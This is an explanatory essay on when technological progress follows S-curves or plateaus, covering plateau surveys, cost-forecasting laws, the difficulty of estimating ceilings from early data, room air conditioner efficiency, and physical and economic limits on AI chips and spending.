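*Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), from the research group AI Impacts, covers 11 measures of performance, from the fuel efficiency of farm tractors to the longest bridge span. Its author, Jeffrey Heninger, looked for visible changes in each graph without running a statistical test. He counted 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21. By his dates, the series were flat or nearly flat for about 44% of the years they cover.

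At least 13 of the 18 plateaus ended within the period covered by the data. For example, the record for the tallest structure hardly rose for 46 years after 1963, until the Burj Khalifa in Dubai beat it by more than a quarter. In 2000, a forecaster would have had 37 years of evidence that the record had reached its limit.

The dates of the plateaus also suggest that many of these technologies had not reached a technical limit. Seven of the 18 plateaus began between 1935 and 1943, in fields as unrelated as bridges, tractors and land speed, and it is unlikely that such different technologies would all reach their limits at about the same time. AI Impacts notes that the Second World War changed research priorities, and lists cheaper fuel and regulation as other possible causes of plateaus. The fuel efficiency of tractors, for example, stopped rising in 1940 and stayed flat for the remaining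 30 years of data, possibly because cheaper fuel gave farmers less reason to want efficient tractors.

Three of the series come from *Patterns of Technological Innovation*, a 1981 book by Devendra Sahal, who also offered an explanation for plateaus. He argued that engineers often work from a technological guidepost, a basic design that keeps a few essential features while engineers make many small improvements to it. Progress stops when they reach the best possible version of that design, and restarts when someone introduces a new guidepost. Each guidepost therefore has its own engineering limit, as the hot filament did in lamps.

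It is hard to know when engineers have reached the best possible version of a technology. Clayton Christensen, who found steady growth in the data density of disk drives, also studied the drives' components in the first of two 1992 papers. Individual components did follow S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels in different firms. Some firms got far more out of an old component than others that had already given up on it. Christensen concluded that expecting a component to plateau can cause the plateau, because a firm that expects no more progress stops working on the component.

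### Steps and waits

Sood and Tellis tested the S-curve more directly in 2005. They followed 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets, including lamps, monitors, printers and car batteries. It used the performance of the best product on sale each year, measured in units such as lumens per watt or pixels per square inch, which gave 804 yearly observations.

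They then built a "step and wait" model, which predicts how large a technology's next improvement will be and when it will arrive. Both predictions combine the technology's own history with that of the other technologies, giving more weight to its own history as that record gets longer. To compare this model with smooth curves, they held back the last five years of data and forecast them from the earlier years. Some versions also used information such as the year a technology was introduced and how many rivals it had.

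| Forecast | Shape | Median error | Median error with extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step and wait | Irregular jumps | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | Flat line | 0.24 | – |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | Constant percentage growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The errors appear to be in natural logarithms, so 0.20 means a forecast was off by about 22%, and 0.45 by about 57%. Without extra information, forecasts that assumed no change were more accurate than those from either the S-curves or the exponential.

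Five years is a short test, so the result is less damning than it sounds. The model estimates that 11 of the 25 technologies typically go more than five years between improvements, and that the filament lamp goes almost 20. For technologies like these, a forecast of "no change" will usually be right over five years whether or not they are near a ceiling. The test also covered roughly the same years for every technology, 2005 to 2009, so one unusual period could have affected all the results.

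Some of the jumps may come from how Sood and colleagues recorded progress. They counted only the best product on sale and assumed no minor improvements happened between the recorded steps. No shape was best for every technology. Among the versions with extra information, step and wait had the smallest error for 10 technologies, the logistic for 5 and the exponential for 1, counting ties.

### Costs that fall exponentially

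Studies of cost cover more technologies and find smoother progress. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected inflation-adjusted unit costs for 62 technologies, such as the cost of a transistor or a kilogram of a chemical. They used every series they could find that ran for at least 10 years without gaps, and the longest ran for 39. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with the actual costs in later years.

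Two of the formulas matter most here. Moore's law, in its general form, has cost c fall exponentially with time t, and Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, has it fall with cumulative production x:

Moore: c = B × exp(−mt)

Wright: c = C × x^(−w)

Wright's law, which relates cost to experience, gave the best forecasts. Moore's law, in which cost falls at a constant rate over time, was close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also finds Wright's law only slightly ahead.

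Sahal had explained why the two are so hard to tell apart. If cumulative production itself grows exponentially, as x = A × exp(gt), then t = ln(x/A)/g. Putting this into Moore's law gives

c = B × (x/A)^(−m/g),

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case. With m = 0.10 and g = 0.20, for example, w is 0.5 and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 29%.

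The two laws give different forecasts once production stops growing. Suppose a factory makes the same number of units every year. Its cumulative output doubles between year 10 and year 20, but the next doubling takes 20 years and the one after that takes 40. Under Wright's law, each doubling still cuts the cost by 29%, but the cost levels off over time because each doubling takes longer. A technology's cost can therefore plateau when its market stops growing, even if the technology hasn't reached a technical limit.

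Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a model that also predicts how wrong its forecasts will be:

ln cₜ = ln cₜ₋₁ + μ + noise

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. Each year's shock permanently changes the cost, so forecast errors accumulate. They estimated μ from the previous five yearly changes and made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies. Once they allowed part of each year's shock to carry over into the next year, the errors grew about as the model predicted as the forecasts looked further ahead.

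The cost forecasts showed no significant bias at horizons of up to 11 years. At longer horizons, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast. Some of the technologies may have been levelling off, but few series were long enough to test such distant forecasts.

A plateau can also arise by chance in the model. The price of solar modules fell by about 10% a year, and the yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. With those figures, the price would fail to fall over a given five-year period 7% to 13% of the time, even if the underlying rate never changed. The higher figure applies if shocks carry over from one year to the next as strongly as Farmer and Lafond estimated. The shortest plateaus in AI Impacts' survey lasted five years, so some of them could be noise.

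Neither cost study shows that technologies lack ceilings, because none of the formulas levels off over time as a logistic does. The series are also short, often only 15 or 20 years, and the early part of a logistic can look like an exponential over that span.

### How a chain of S-curves becomes an exponential

Progress can stay exponential for a long time even though each technology levels off, if a new technology takes over whenever an old one flattens. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on DNA sequencing and computing, describes decades of exponential progress in computer hardware as many S-curves added together.

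A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that a new generation of some technology arrives every T years. Each follows the same S-curve f, but with a ceiling r times as high as the one before. At time t, generation j performs at

r^j × f(t − jT),

and the frontier is whichever generation is best at that moment. After another T years, each generation stands where its predecessor stood, only r times as high, so

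frontier(t + T) = r × frontier(t).

The frontier grows by the same factor in every interval, so its growth is exponential with small bumps. If the ceiling quadruples every 10 years, the frontier grows by about 15% a year on average, even though every generation levels off. Each generation must grow faster than that average in its early years to overtake the last.

The trend stays exponential only while new generations keep arriving on schedule and each raises the ceiling by the same factor. If the next generation is late, the best available performance levels off. The past trend doesn't directly show whether a next generation exists, so a forecaster has to look for candidates in laboratories.

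A chain of S-curves also needs a single measure on which every generation competes. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen argues that newcomers to the disk drive industry had an advantage in architecture, the way the parts fit together, but not in components. Smaller drives held less data than larger ones, so they looked like a step backwards on a graph of storage capacity, but they sold at first to makers of smaller computers, who cared more about physical size.

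The airspeed record rose through a series of technologies and then stopped rising. A propeller-driven Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h in 1939, and a jet-powered Gloster Meteor reached 976 km/h in 1945. In July 1976, the SR-71, an American spy plane, reached 3,530 km/h. The record rose by about 4% a year from 1939 to 1976 but has not changed in the 50 years since.

Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the end to ramjets reaching their limit at about this speed and to a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. A ramjet uses the plane's own speed to compress the incoming air. The last engines in the series, the SR-71's, were turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed. Faster flight was physically possible. In 1967 the X-15, an American rocket plane, had already flown at 7,274 km/h, but its flight doesn't count towards the same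 record because a bomber carried it into the air.

Lack of demand is the more convincing explanation. Satellites could photograph other countries without a crew, so there was little reason to pay for a faster spy plane. Regulation probably mattered less, because the record planes were military and the American ban on supersonic flight over land applied to civil aircraft.

### What the samples leave out

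The AI Impacts survey may overstate how common plateaus are, because most of its series come from the group's earlier investigation of discontinuous progress, which looked for sudden jumps in technological trends. A trend with sudden jumps is likely to have long flat stretches between them.

The selection in the cost studies works the other way. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 series and dropped 13 because the evidence of improvement was too weak, among them nuclear electricity and crude oil. This makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but it removes the ones most likely to have stalled. Of the 53 that remained, 39 were chemicals. Most of the chemical data come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis, which made many chemicals more expensive to produce.

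Eight of the 11 series in the AI Impacts survey are records. A record can only rise or stay flat, and it tends to level off even when nothing about the technology changes. If engineers kept making attempts whose results varied at random around the same average, the first attempt would always be a record, the second would have a 1 in 2 chance of beating it, and the nth would have a 1 in n chance of setting a new record. On average, the first 100 attempts would produce about five records and the next 100 only 0.7. The graph would show rapid early progress and then a plateau, even though the technology had neither improved nor approached a limit. Real engineers do learn, so this exaggerates the problem, but a flat record is still weak evidence of a ceiling. Averages can mislead in the opposite direction. The average American window unit, for example, kept improving while the best model did not.

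Whether improvement levels off can depend on what one measures, even for a single product. Farmer and Lafond's data also include phthalic anhydride, which firms struggled to make more efficiently from naphthalene after 1958. Its cost fell by about 8% a year over an 18-year period that probably overlaps with the stall in the naphthalene process. The product could keep getting cheaper because its makers had other ways to save money, such as switching to orthoxylene.

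## How can an S-curve be recognised in data, and how early?

Forecasters can usually recognise an S-curve only after its inflection point, when yearly gains have started to shrink. Before then, curves with very different ceilings fit the data about equally well. Later data narrow the range of possible ceilings, but only if the technology follows the chosen formula. The average efficiency of American room air conditioners fits a logistic curve closely, yet the best-fitting curve makes a poor forecast.

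### The procedure

1. Choose a measure that keeps the same definition throughout the series, and note whether it has a built-in maximum.
2. Separate the frontier from the average and fit each one on its own.
3. Pick a trial ceiling L and plot ln(y/(L − y)) against time. In the logistic formula y/(L − y) equals exp(k(t − t0)), so its logarithm is k(t − t0), a straight line with slope k that crosses zero at the inflection point. If the points bend upwards, the trial ceiling is too low. If they flatten, it is too high.
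4. Fit the curve. The plot is good for inspecting the data, but it magnifies errors near the ceiling. With a ceiling of 11, an error of 0.1 moves a point at 10.18 about 3.6 times as far as a point at 5.98. For the final estimate it is better to have a computer vary L, k and t0 until the errors in y itself are as small as possible.
5. Hold back the last few years of data, fit both a logistic and an exponential to the rest, and compare their forecasts for the years held back.
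6. Report a range for the ceiling as well as the best estimate.

The fifth step matters because a close fit is weak evidence. *Sigmoids behaving badly* quotes a 1998 study in which Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known formulas and found that measures of fit alone could not reliably identify which formula had produced them. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fitted logistic curves to French COVID-19 cases from 4 to 20 March 2020, leaving out a few days at the start or the end. Every curve accounted for over 99% of the variation in the data (an R² above 0.99), but leaving out the most recent days changed the curves much more than leaving out the earliest ones.

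Forecasters often use the bootstrap to get the range in the sixth step. They take the gaps between the data and the fitted curve, add them back to the curve in random order, fit again, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 90% of the resulting ceilings is the range. *Uncertainty when forecasting s-curves* (2020), a tutorial, warns that such ranges are not always reliable and describes a variant that is sometimes more robust. Neither version accounts for the possibility that the logistic is the wrong formula.

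### Why early data leave the ceiling open

A small simulation shows the problem. It follows a technology with a ceiling of 100 and a growth rate k of 10% a year, recording its performance every three years as it rises from 5 to 30. Each reading has an error of up to 4.5% in either direction. The errors are the first eight digits of pi minus 4.5, so the first digit, 3, gives an error of −1.5%. The table shows straight-line fits to these eight points, made as in the third step. The last row assumes no ceiling, so its line is fitted to ln(y). The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between the curve and the data.

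| Trial ceiling | Fitted k | Typical error | Forecast 30 years after the last point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the true one) | 10.2% | 2.2% | 90 |
| 200 | 9.4% | 2.7% | 151 |
| None (exponential) | 8.8% | 3.4% | 438 |

The added errors alone average 2.6%, so a forecaster would have no good reason to reject the ceiling of 200. Even the exponential looks acceptable, but the forecasts differ by a factor of almost five.

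The ceiling affects early data only through the braking factor, 1 − y/L. When performance is 10, this factor reduces growth by 10% if the ceiling is 100 and by 5% if it is 200. A slightly lower k offsets most of that difference. After another 18 years, when performance reaches 72, the difference is visible. Even in data without noise, the line for a ceiling of 200 then misses both ends of the series by roughly 12%.

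Much larger simulations give similar results. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports some 35,000 fits to simulated data, which Modis carried out with Alain Debecker. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) repeats the rule with 95% confidence, but the 90% figure is safer because it comes from the original study.

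The uncertainty grows quickly when less of the curve has been observed. Debecker and Modis (2020), in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, reproduce a chart of fits to the first 20% of a logistic curve. Among those fits, a 10% lower growth rate can go with a ceiling twice as high. In the simulated example above, k similarly fell by 8% when the ceiling doubled. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) also finds an extremely wide range for the ceiling when the data come only from the early and middle parts of the curve. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, some forecasters trust no estimate of the ceiling made before the midpoint.

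All these simulations assume that the data really come from a logistic, which makes the task easier than it is in practice. *Sigmoids behaving badly* describes a curve that grows at a constant percentage until it reaches half its ceiling, and only then starts to slow:

dy/dt = y × min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Below L/2 the smaller of the two terms is always 1, so L drops out of the equation. Curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the lowest starts to bend, and nobody could tell them apart before that point, even with perfect measurements. Something like this could happen when a product spreads first among enthusiasts and later among everyone else, because sales to the enthusiasts may contain no information about the second group. Fitting a logistic to such data still produces a definite ceiling, but that ceiling comes from the logistic formula rather than from the data.

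Estimates of the ceiling also tend to be too low. Modis, who estimates that he has fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves, warns that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as possible. To compensate, he fits the same data several times with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling, "within reason". His forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low after ten years. He fairly points out that this was within the expected error, but a forecast with a 20% margin can rule out little.

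Epidemics provide the quickest test on real data because an outbreak can end within months. During the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, the second wave reached its turning point on about 24 May. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* calculates what a forecaster could have estimated on each date. Data up to 25 May gave a final total of 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271, and by 6 June it had settled at 249, just outside the first range. The turning point became detectable only a week after it had passed. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, which studied Zika in Brazil, likewise found that estimates of final outbreak size converged only when the data ran slightly past the turning point.

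### Fitting the American room units

The average efficiency of American room air conditioners seems to be a better case, because its growth had clearly slowed by 2010. The Buildings Energy Data Book's *Room Air Conditioner Capacities and Energy Efficiencies* (2012) gives the averages, and the fits here use the eight years of data tabulated earlier, which span 1972 to 2010.

With a trial ceiling of 11, the average EER of 5.98 in 1972 becomes ln(5.98/(11 − 5.98)), or 0.17, and the 10.18 of 2010 becomes ln(10.18/(11 − 10.18)), or 2.52. All eight points lie close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.987. A ceiling of 13 fits almost as well, with an R² of 0.982. Both lines would look convincing on a graph, but the average unit of 2010 could improve by only 8% before reaching a ceiling of 11, compared with 28% for a ceiling of 13.

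The table compares these two ceilings with a third, the Carnot limit of about 123, and with an exponential. It also shows what an analyst would have forecast in 1990, using only the first four points. Errors and forecasts are in units of EER.

| Trial ceiling | Typical error, 1972–1990 | Forecast for 2010, made from those years | Typical error, 1972–2010 | Forecast for 2026, made from those years |
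|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.17 | 10.2 | 0.15 | 10.7 |
| 13 | 0.13 | 10.8 | 0.18 | 11.4 |
| 123 (Carnot limit) | 0.07 | 12.9 | 0.33 | 13.3 |
| None (exponential) | 0.07 | 13.1 | 0.34 | 13.4 |

An analyst in 1990 would have preferred the exponential, which fitted the data more than twice as well as the curve with a ceiling of 11. But the exponential would have overestimated the 2010 average by 29%, while the curve with a ceiling of 11 gives almost exactly the right answer. Nobody had grounds to choose that ceiling in 1990, and a unit with an EER of 12.0 had already been on sale since 1987.

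By 2010 the curve with a ceiling of 11 fitted best of the four, but it soon proved too low as well. According to ASAP, typical units under 8,000 Btu per hour have had to reach a CEER of at least 11.0 since 2014. The fitted curve puts the average for that year at 10.3 and never reaches 11. The standard that took effect in May 2026 implies a minimum above 13 for small units, so the ceiling of 13 also looks too low. The exponential curve comes closest to these later standards, even though it had the worst fit.

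This second comparison is rougher than the first because the minimums apply to small units, while the fitted averages cover all sizes. The rating also changed from EER to CEER, so a CEER of 13 may not equal an EER of 13 in the old test. This change matters less for the 2014 minimum of 11.0, because a single-speed unit that meets it has an EER of at least 11.

The curves also fail when extended back to 1962. The logistic with a ceiling of 11 gives an average of 4.1, the one with a ceiling of 13 gives 4.9, and the exponential gives 5.5. All three are below 5.9, the rating of the least efficient of the eleven typical units listed that year.

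The average efficiency of air conditioners depended on decisions that no one could have predicted from a curve. Congress and the Department of Energy set the minimums, and electricity prices and the cost of parts affected what people bought. Modis argues that an S-curve needs a reason behind it, such as a species that multiplies and competes for a limited resource, although he accepts a good fit over a large part of the curve as an argument in itself. The air conditioner data up to 2010 fit well enough to meet the second criterion, but the first is harder to meet because an efficiency rating does not multiply or compete for anything.

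### When a known limit helps

If the forecaster knows the ceiling, only k and t0 have to be estimated, and early data determine those fairly well. In the simulated example, a forecaster who knew the ceiling was 100 would have predicted 90 for a date 30 years later, and the true value is just under 90. Knowing the ceiling helps most in forecasts of adoption, because a share, such as the share of homes with a refrigerator, cannot exceed 100%. Adoption may still level off well below 100%, so that figure is only an upper bound on the ceiling.

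Other outside knowledge can serve the same purpose. The Zika researchers knew that mosquitoes become scarce in Brazil from May each year, so the outbreak had probably passed its turning point before then. When they fixed a plausible turning point in advance, the estimated size of the outbreak converged as more data came in.

A physical limit helps a forecaster only if the technology can get near it. Silicon solar cells have reached 27.8% efficiency, and their limit is about 29.4%. A forecaster can safely say that an ordinary silicon cell will improve by at most another 6% relative to that record, whatever the past trend looks like. A motor that is already 97% efficient can improve by only about 3%, so the limit almost entirely determines the forecast.

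For room air conditioners, the physical limit on efficiency is correct but useless for forecasting. Using the Carnot limit as the ceiling lowers the EER forecast made in 1990 for 2010 only from 13.1 to 12.9, while the actual average was 10.18. The economic limit took effect first, at an EER of about 10 for small units in the 1990s. In such a case, a forecaster who uses the physical limit as the ceiling will expect rapid progress to continue for decades, and may feel more certain of it because the limit comes from thermodynamics.

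Using the economic limit as the ceiling would not have worked for long either, because the average passed 10 in 2006. An economic limit moves when electricity prices change or parts become cheaper, but L in the logistic formula is a constant. It is more useful to treat the physical limit as the highest value any forecast may reach, and to estimate separately what buyers will pay for.

### Bends that come from the measure

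Some measures level off even when progress is steady. Suppose a parcel-sorting machine halves its error rate every year. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, then to 87.5%, 93.8% and 96.9%. The yearly gains shrink from 25 points to about 3, and the graph flattens just below 100%, even though the error rate is still halving. The same happens with any score that has a maximum of 100%, so a plateau in such a score is no evidence that the underlying technology has met a limit. The error rate would fall in a straight line if plotted on a logarithmic axis.

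A logarithmic axis hides the S shape of a logistic curve. Equal distances on the axis represent equal percentage changes, so an exponential appears as a straight line. The slope of a logistic on this axis is its relative growth rate, k(1 − y/L), which falls from the start. The curve therefore begins almost straight and then flattens, and its inflection point is not visible.

Growth without a ceiling can also flatten on a logarithmic axis. If the EER rises by 0.2 every year, the line flattens because percentage growth falls from 3.3% at an EER of 6 to 2% at an EER of 10.

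Inverting the measure has a similar effect, because each further point of EER saves fewer watts than the last. If EER rises in a straight line, a chart of watts for the same machines will show improvement slowing. Both charts are accurate, so it makes sense to check whether a plateau still appears on a different axis before looking for its cause.

National averages can flatten even though nearly every device improves. In *Divergence of Trends in US and UK Aggregate Exergy Efficiencies 1960−2010*, Brockway, Barrett and colleagues (2014) calculated the second-law efficiency of the British and American economies. This is the minimum energy each task requires divided by the part of the energy supplied that can do work. British efficiency rose from 9% in 1960 to 15% around 2008, while American efficiency stayed at about 11% from 1960 to 2010.

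Their explanation is efficiency dilution, a shift towards tasks with low second-law efficiency. Air conditioning, one of those tasks, grew from 10% to 20% of American electricity use. The overall second-law efficiency of American electricity use fell from 11% to 8%, cancelling a gain in heating efficiency from 9% to 13%.

If a country uses 90% of its energy for a task with an efficiency of 15% and the rest for one with an efficiency of 5%, its average efficiency is 14%. If both tasks then become a tenth more efficient while the second grows to 40% of energy use, the average falls to 12.1%. Someone who fitted an S-curve to that average would find a ceiling even though no machine in the country had reached one.

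The American plateau also depends on how efficiency is measured. Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr put the country's efficiency at 8% in 1960, and a later extension of their work put it at 14% in 2010, a rise of three quarters. Brockway and colleagues trace the difference between their 2010 figure and this one mainly to electricity, where they applied the Carnot limit to cooling and divided up the uses more finely. Applying the limit is an improvement in principle, since the earlier studies left it out for air conditioning.

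For cars, though, Brockway and colleagues put a ceiling into the calculation themselves. They had few measurements from before 2005, so they estimated efficiency from fuel economy, using

efficiency = 35% × (1 − exp(−0.025x)),

where x is in miles per gallon. The 35% is an assumed maximum, based on the best engines of the time. A car that does 20 miles per gallon comes out at 14%, and one that does 40 comes out at 22%. The estimated efficiency of cars therefore levels off as fuel economy rises, whatever happens under the bonnet. Anyone who later fits an S-curve to such figures may simply recover the assumption.

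### Plateaus forecast too early, and one too late

Oil is the classic case of forecasters predicting a plateau too soon. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert modelled the total amount of oil extracted as an S-curve, which means yearly production follows a bell curve that peaks at the S-curve's inflection point. He predicted an American peak around 1970 and a global one between 1985 and 2000. American output did peak in 1970, though shale drilling took it past that record in 2018. *Sigmoids behaving badly* shows that forecasters kept predicting an imminent global peak while production kept rising. They had plenty of data and a sound reason to expect a ceiling, since the amount of oil is finite.

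Forecasts of COVID-19 failed faster. A peer-reviewed paper published in July 2020 forecast a total of about 14 million infections worldwide, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Anders Sandberg and colleagues also refitted a logistic curve to a simulated outbreak as new data came in. The estimated inflection point kept moving later along with the forecast date until the real one arrived. A forecaster who relies on such fits will keep concluding that the slowdown is about to begin.

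One of Astral Codex Ten's three examples outside epidemics and oil is a chart by the researcher A. E. Hoekstra that compares actual solar installations with successive official forecasts. Year after year, the forecasts show new installations levelling off, but installations keep growing. The essay attributes the forecasts to a "World Energy Organization", but they almost certainly come from the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. The agency presents its projections as scenarios that depend on government policy, so they are not simple S-curve fits, but repeating the same error for years is still hard to excuse.

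Another example, in which the curve runs downwards, is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The projections repeatedly showed the decline slowing soon after they were made, but the real rates kept falling. According to the essay, South Korea's rate may finally have levelled off, while those of Colombia and Chile were still declining. The essay's third example is a sigmoid fitted in early 2026 to measurements of AI systems, which the next model released soon exceeded.

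The essay includes these cases because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often forecasters predict a plateau too early. But they are consistent with the bias Modis found in his fitting programs.

Forecasts that put a plateau too late are harder to find. The closest example is from Spain's first wave of COVID-19. *Predictability* (2020) fitted an epidemic model to data from before the peak and estimated only a 26% chance that the epidemic would peak at all. Active cases peaked around 18 April 2020. But the government had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the forecast may have been reasonable for the rules in force when the data were collected.

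The exponential fitted to room air conditioners up to 1990 is a clearer error, although nobody is known to have published it. It shows why forecasts that expect growth to last too long seldom appear in such collections. Someone who extends an exponential never names a date for the plateau, so when growth slows, the mistake looks like ordinary optimism rather than a failed S-curve forecast. Farmer and Lafond's test of cost forecasts is the closest thing to a systematic count, and in it exponential trends were slightly too optimistic only at long horizons.

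## What could limit the chips, money and methods behind AI?

Money will probably limit AI's growth before physics does. If spending on AI hardware kept growing at recent rates, it would exceed the output of today's world economy in the first half of the 2030s. Present transistor technology could perhaps become another few hundred times more energy efficient, and the physical minimum for the energy ordinary chips use is much further off. Nobody has derived a limit for the methods used to train AI.

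### The least energy a computation can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out what thermodynamics requires of a computer that erases information. Take a memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell goes from two possible states to one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings, at temperature T, have to gain at least that much by taking up heat Q:

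Q/T ≥ k ln 2, and therefore Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Like the Carnot limit, it follows from the second law of thermodynamics and doesn't depend on how the machine works.

NVIDIA rates its Rubin GPU, a current AI chip, at 35 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per second in training, and fits 40,000 of them into a 100-megawatt data centre. Each GPU therefore accounts for 2,500 watts, including its share of the cooling, networking and other chips. Dividing that power by the operation rate gives 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, about 25 million times the Landauer limit for one bit.

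That comparison is too harsh, because a single operation erases many bits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the gate keeps no record of which. If all four input pairs are equally likely, 2 bits of information go in and on average only 0.81 come out.

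A multiplication takes many such gates. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) starts from a four-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders, which needs about 300 transistors. Typically a tenth of them switch at a time, so one operation takes at least 30 switches. If each switch erases one bit, the minimum rises to 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation. The Rubin GPU uses 830,000 times as much, so its efficiency is about 0.0001% of the limit, compared with 10% for the best American window air conditioner of 2010.

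The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, not to computing as such, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle go below this minimum. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* describes this approach, called reversible computing, in which the inputs can always be reconstructed from the outputs. Reversible chips would need a very different design, though, and Ho and colleagues leave them out of their estimate.

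### How far can present transistors go?

Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated an engineering limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all processors. They started from the Landauer limit and added what a working chip needs.

A transistor that stored a bit with only kT ln 2 of energy, the Landauer limit for one bit, would flip at random from heat. To be reliable, it needs 10 to 350 times as much. Control circuits can raise the number of switches per operation from 30 to 3,000. At the geometric midpoints of these two ranges, the transistors alone use about 18,000 times the Landauer limit per operation.

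The wires between the transistors probably use even more. A chip has to charge them to send a signal, which takes energy of about

E = C × L × N × V²,

where C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged per operation and V the voltage. The capacitance per metre has barely changed since 2007. Halving the voltage would save three quarters of the energy, but transistors that run far below today's 0.7 volts or so leak current and make errors.

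| | Joules per four-bit operation | Multiple of the Landauer limit for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 erasures at the Landauer limit | 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 30 |
| Best estimate for CMOS | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 74,000 |
| Rubin GPU, with its share of the data centre | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 25 million |

By this estimate, efficiency could improve another 207-fold over NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, a range of about 40 to 1,000. The newer Rubin is further from the limit in the table, with room for about a 340-fold improvement. This is partly because its figure includes the whole data centre, and partly because Ho and colleagues assumed that a four-bit operation takes a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, while Rubin performs only about nine times as many four-bit operations as 16-bit ones.

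Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that efficiency doubles every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also gives the 40% figure, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean 29% a year. Chips would reach the estimated limit, a 207-fold gain over the H100, in about 2038 at the faster rate and 2043 at the slower one. Uncertainty about the limit itself widens the range to between the early 2030s and around 2050.

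The price of electricity also limits how cheap computing can get. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the cost of running it for five years at about $3,000, so for now hardware accounts for most of the cost. But even if chips were free, a dollar of electricity at 10 cents per kWh would buy at most about 10²² 16-bit operations, roughly 2,000 times what a dollar buys on a fully used H100.

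### The forecast of a plateau between 2027 and 2035

An older forecast had GPUs levelling off much sooner. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores (the units that calculate in parallel) explained nearly all the progress in performance. The paper assumed that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and that each core needs some minimum number of transistors. With both trends extended to their limits, the model projected that progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second.

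It is too early to judge the predicted dates, but the best GPUs have already reached the bottom of the predicted range. NVIDIA lists Rubin at 1.3 × 10¹⁴. According to Wccftech, each Rubin GPU joins two pieces of silicon, both as large as a chip-printing machine can expose at once, so a single piece is still below the range. The model also leaves out stacking chips in layers, which could raise the limit.

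More importantly, AI developers have largely stopped depending on the measure in the forecast, ordinary 32-bit operations per second. It excludes tensor cores, circuits built for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work in AI. Using tensor cores, Rubin performs about 30 times as many 16-bit operations per second as ordinary 32-bit ones, and 270 times as many four-bit operations. Ordinary 32-bit performance could level off in 2030, as predicted, without slowing AI training.

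Lower precision can't provide such gains for much longer. According to Epoch's overview of AI chips, common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little or no room to shrink further. Designers can still improve other parts of the system. In the year covered by Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents also depend on memory and the links between chips, which raw computing capacity doesn't measure.

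### How long can spending keep growing?

Epoch AI estimates that the number of operations used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The performance of a single chip grows only about 1.6-fold a year, so most of the increase comes from using more chips and running them for longer, which takes more electricity and money.

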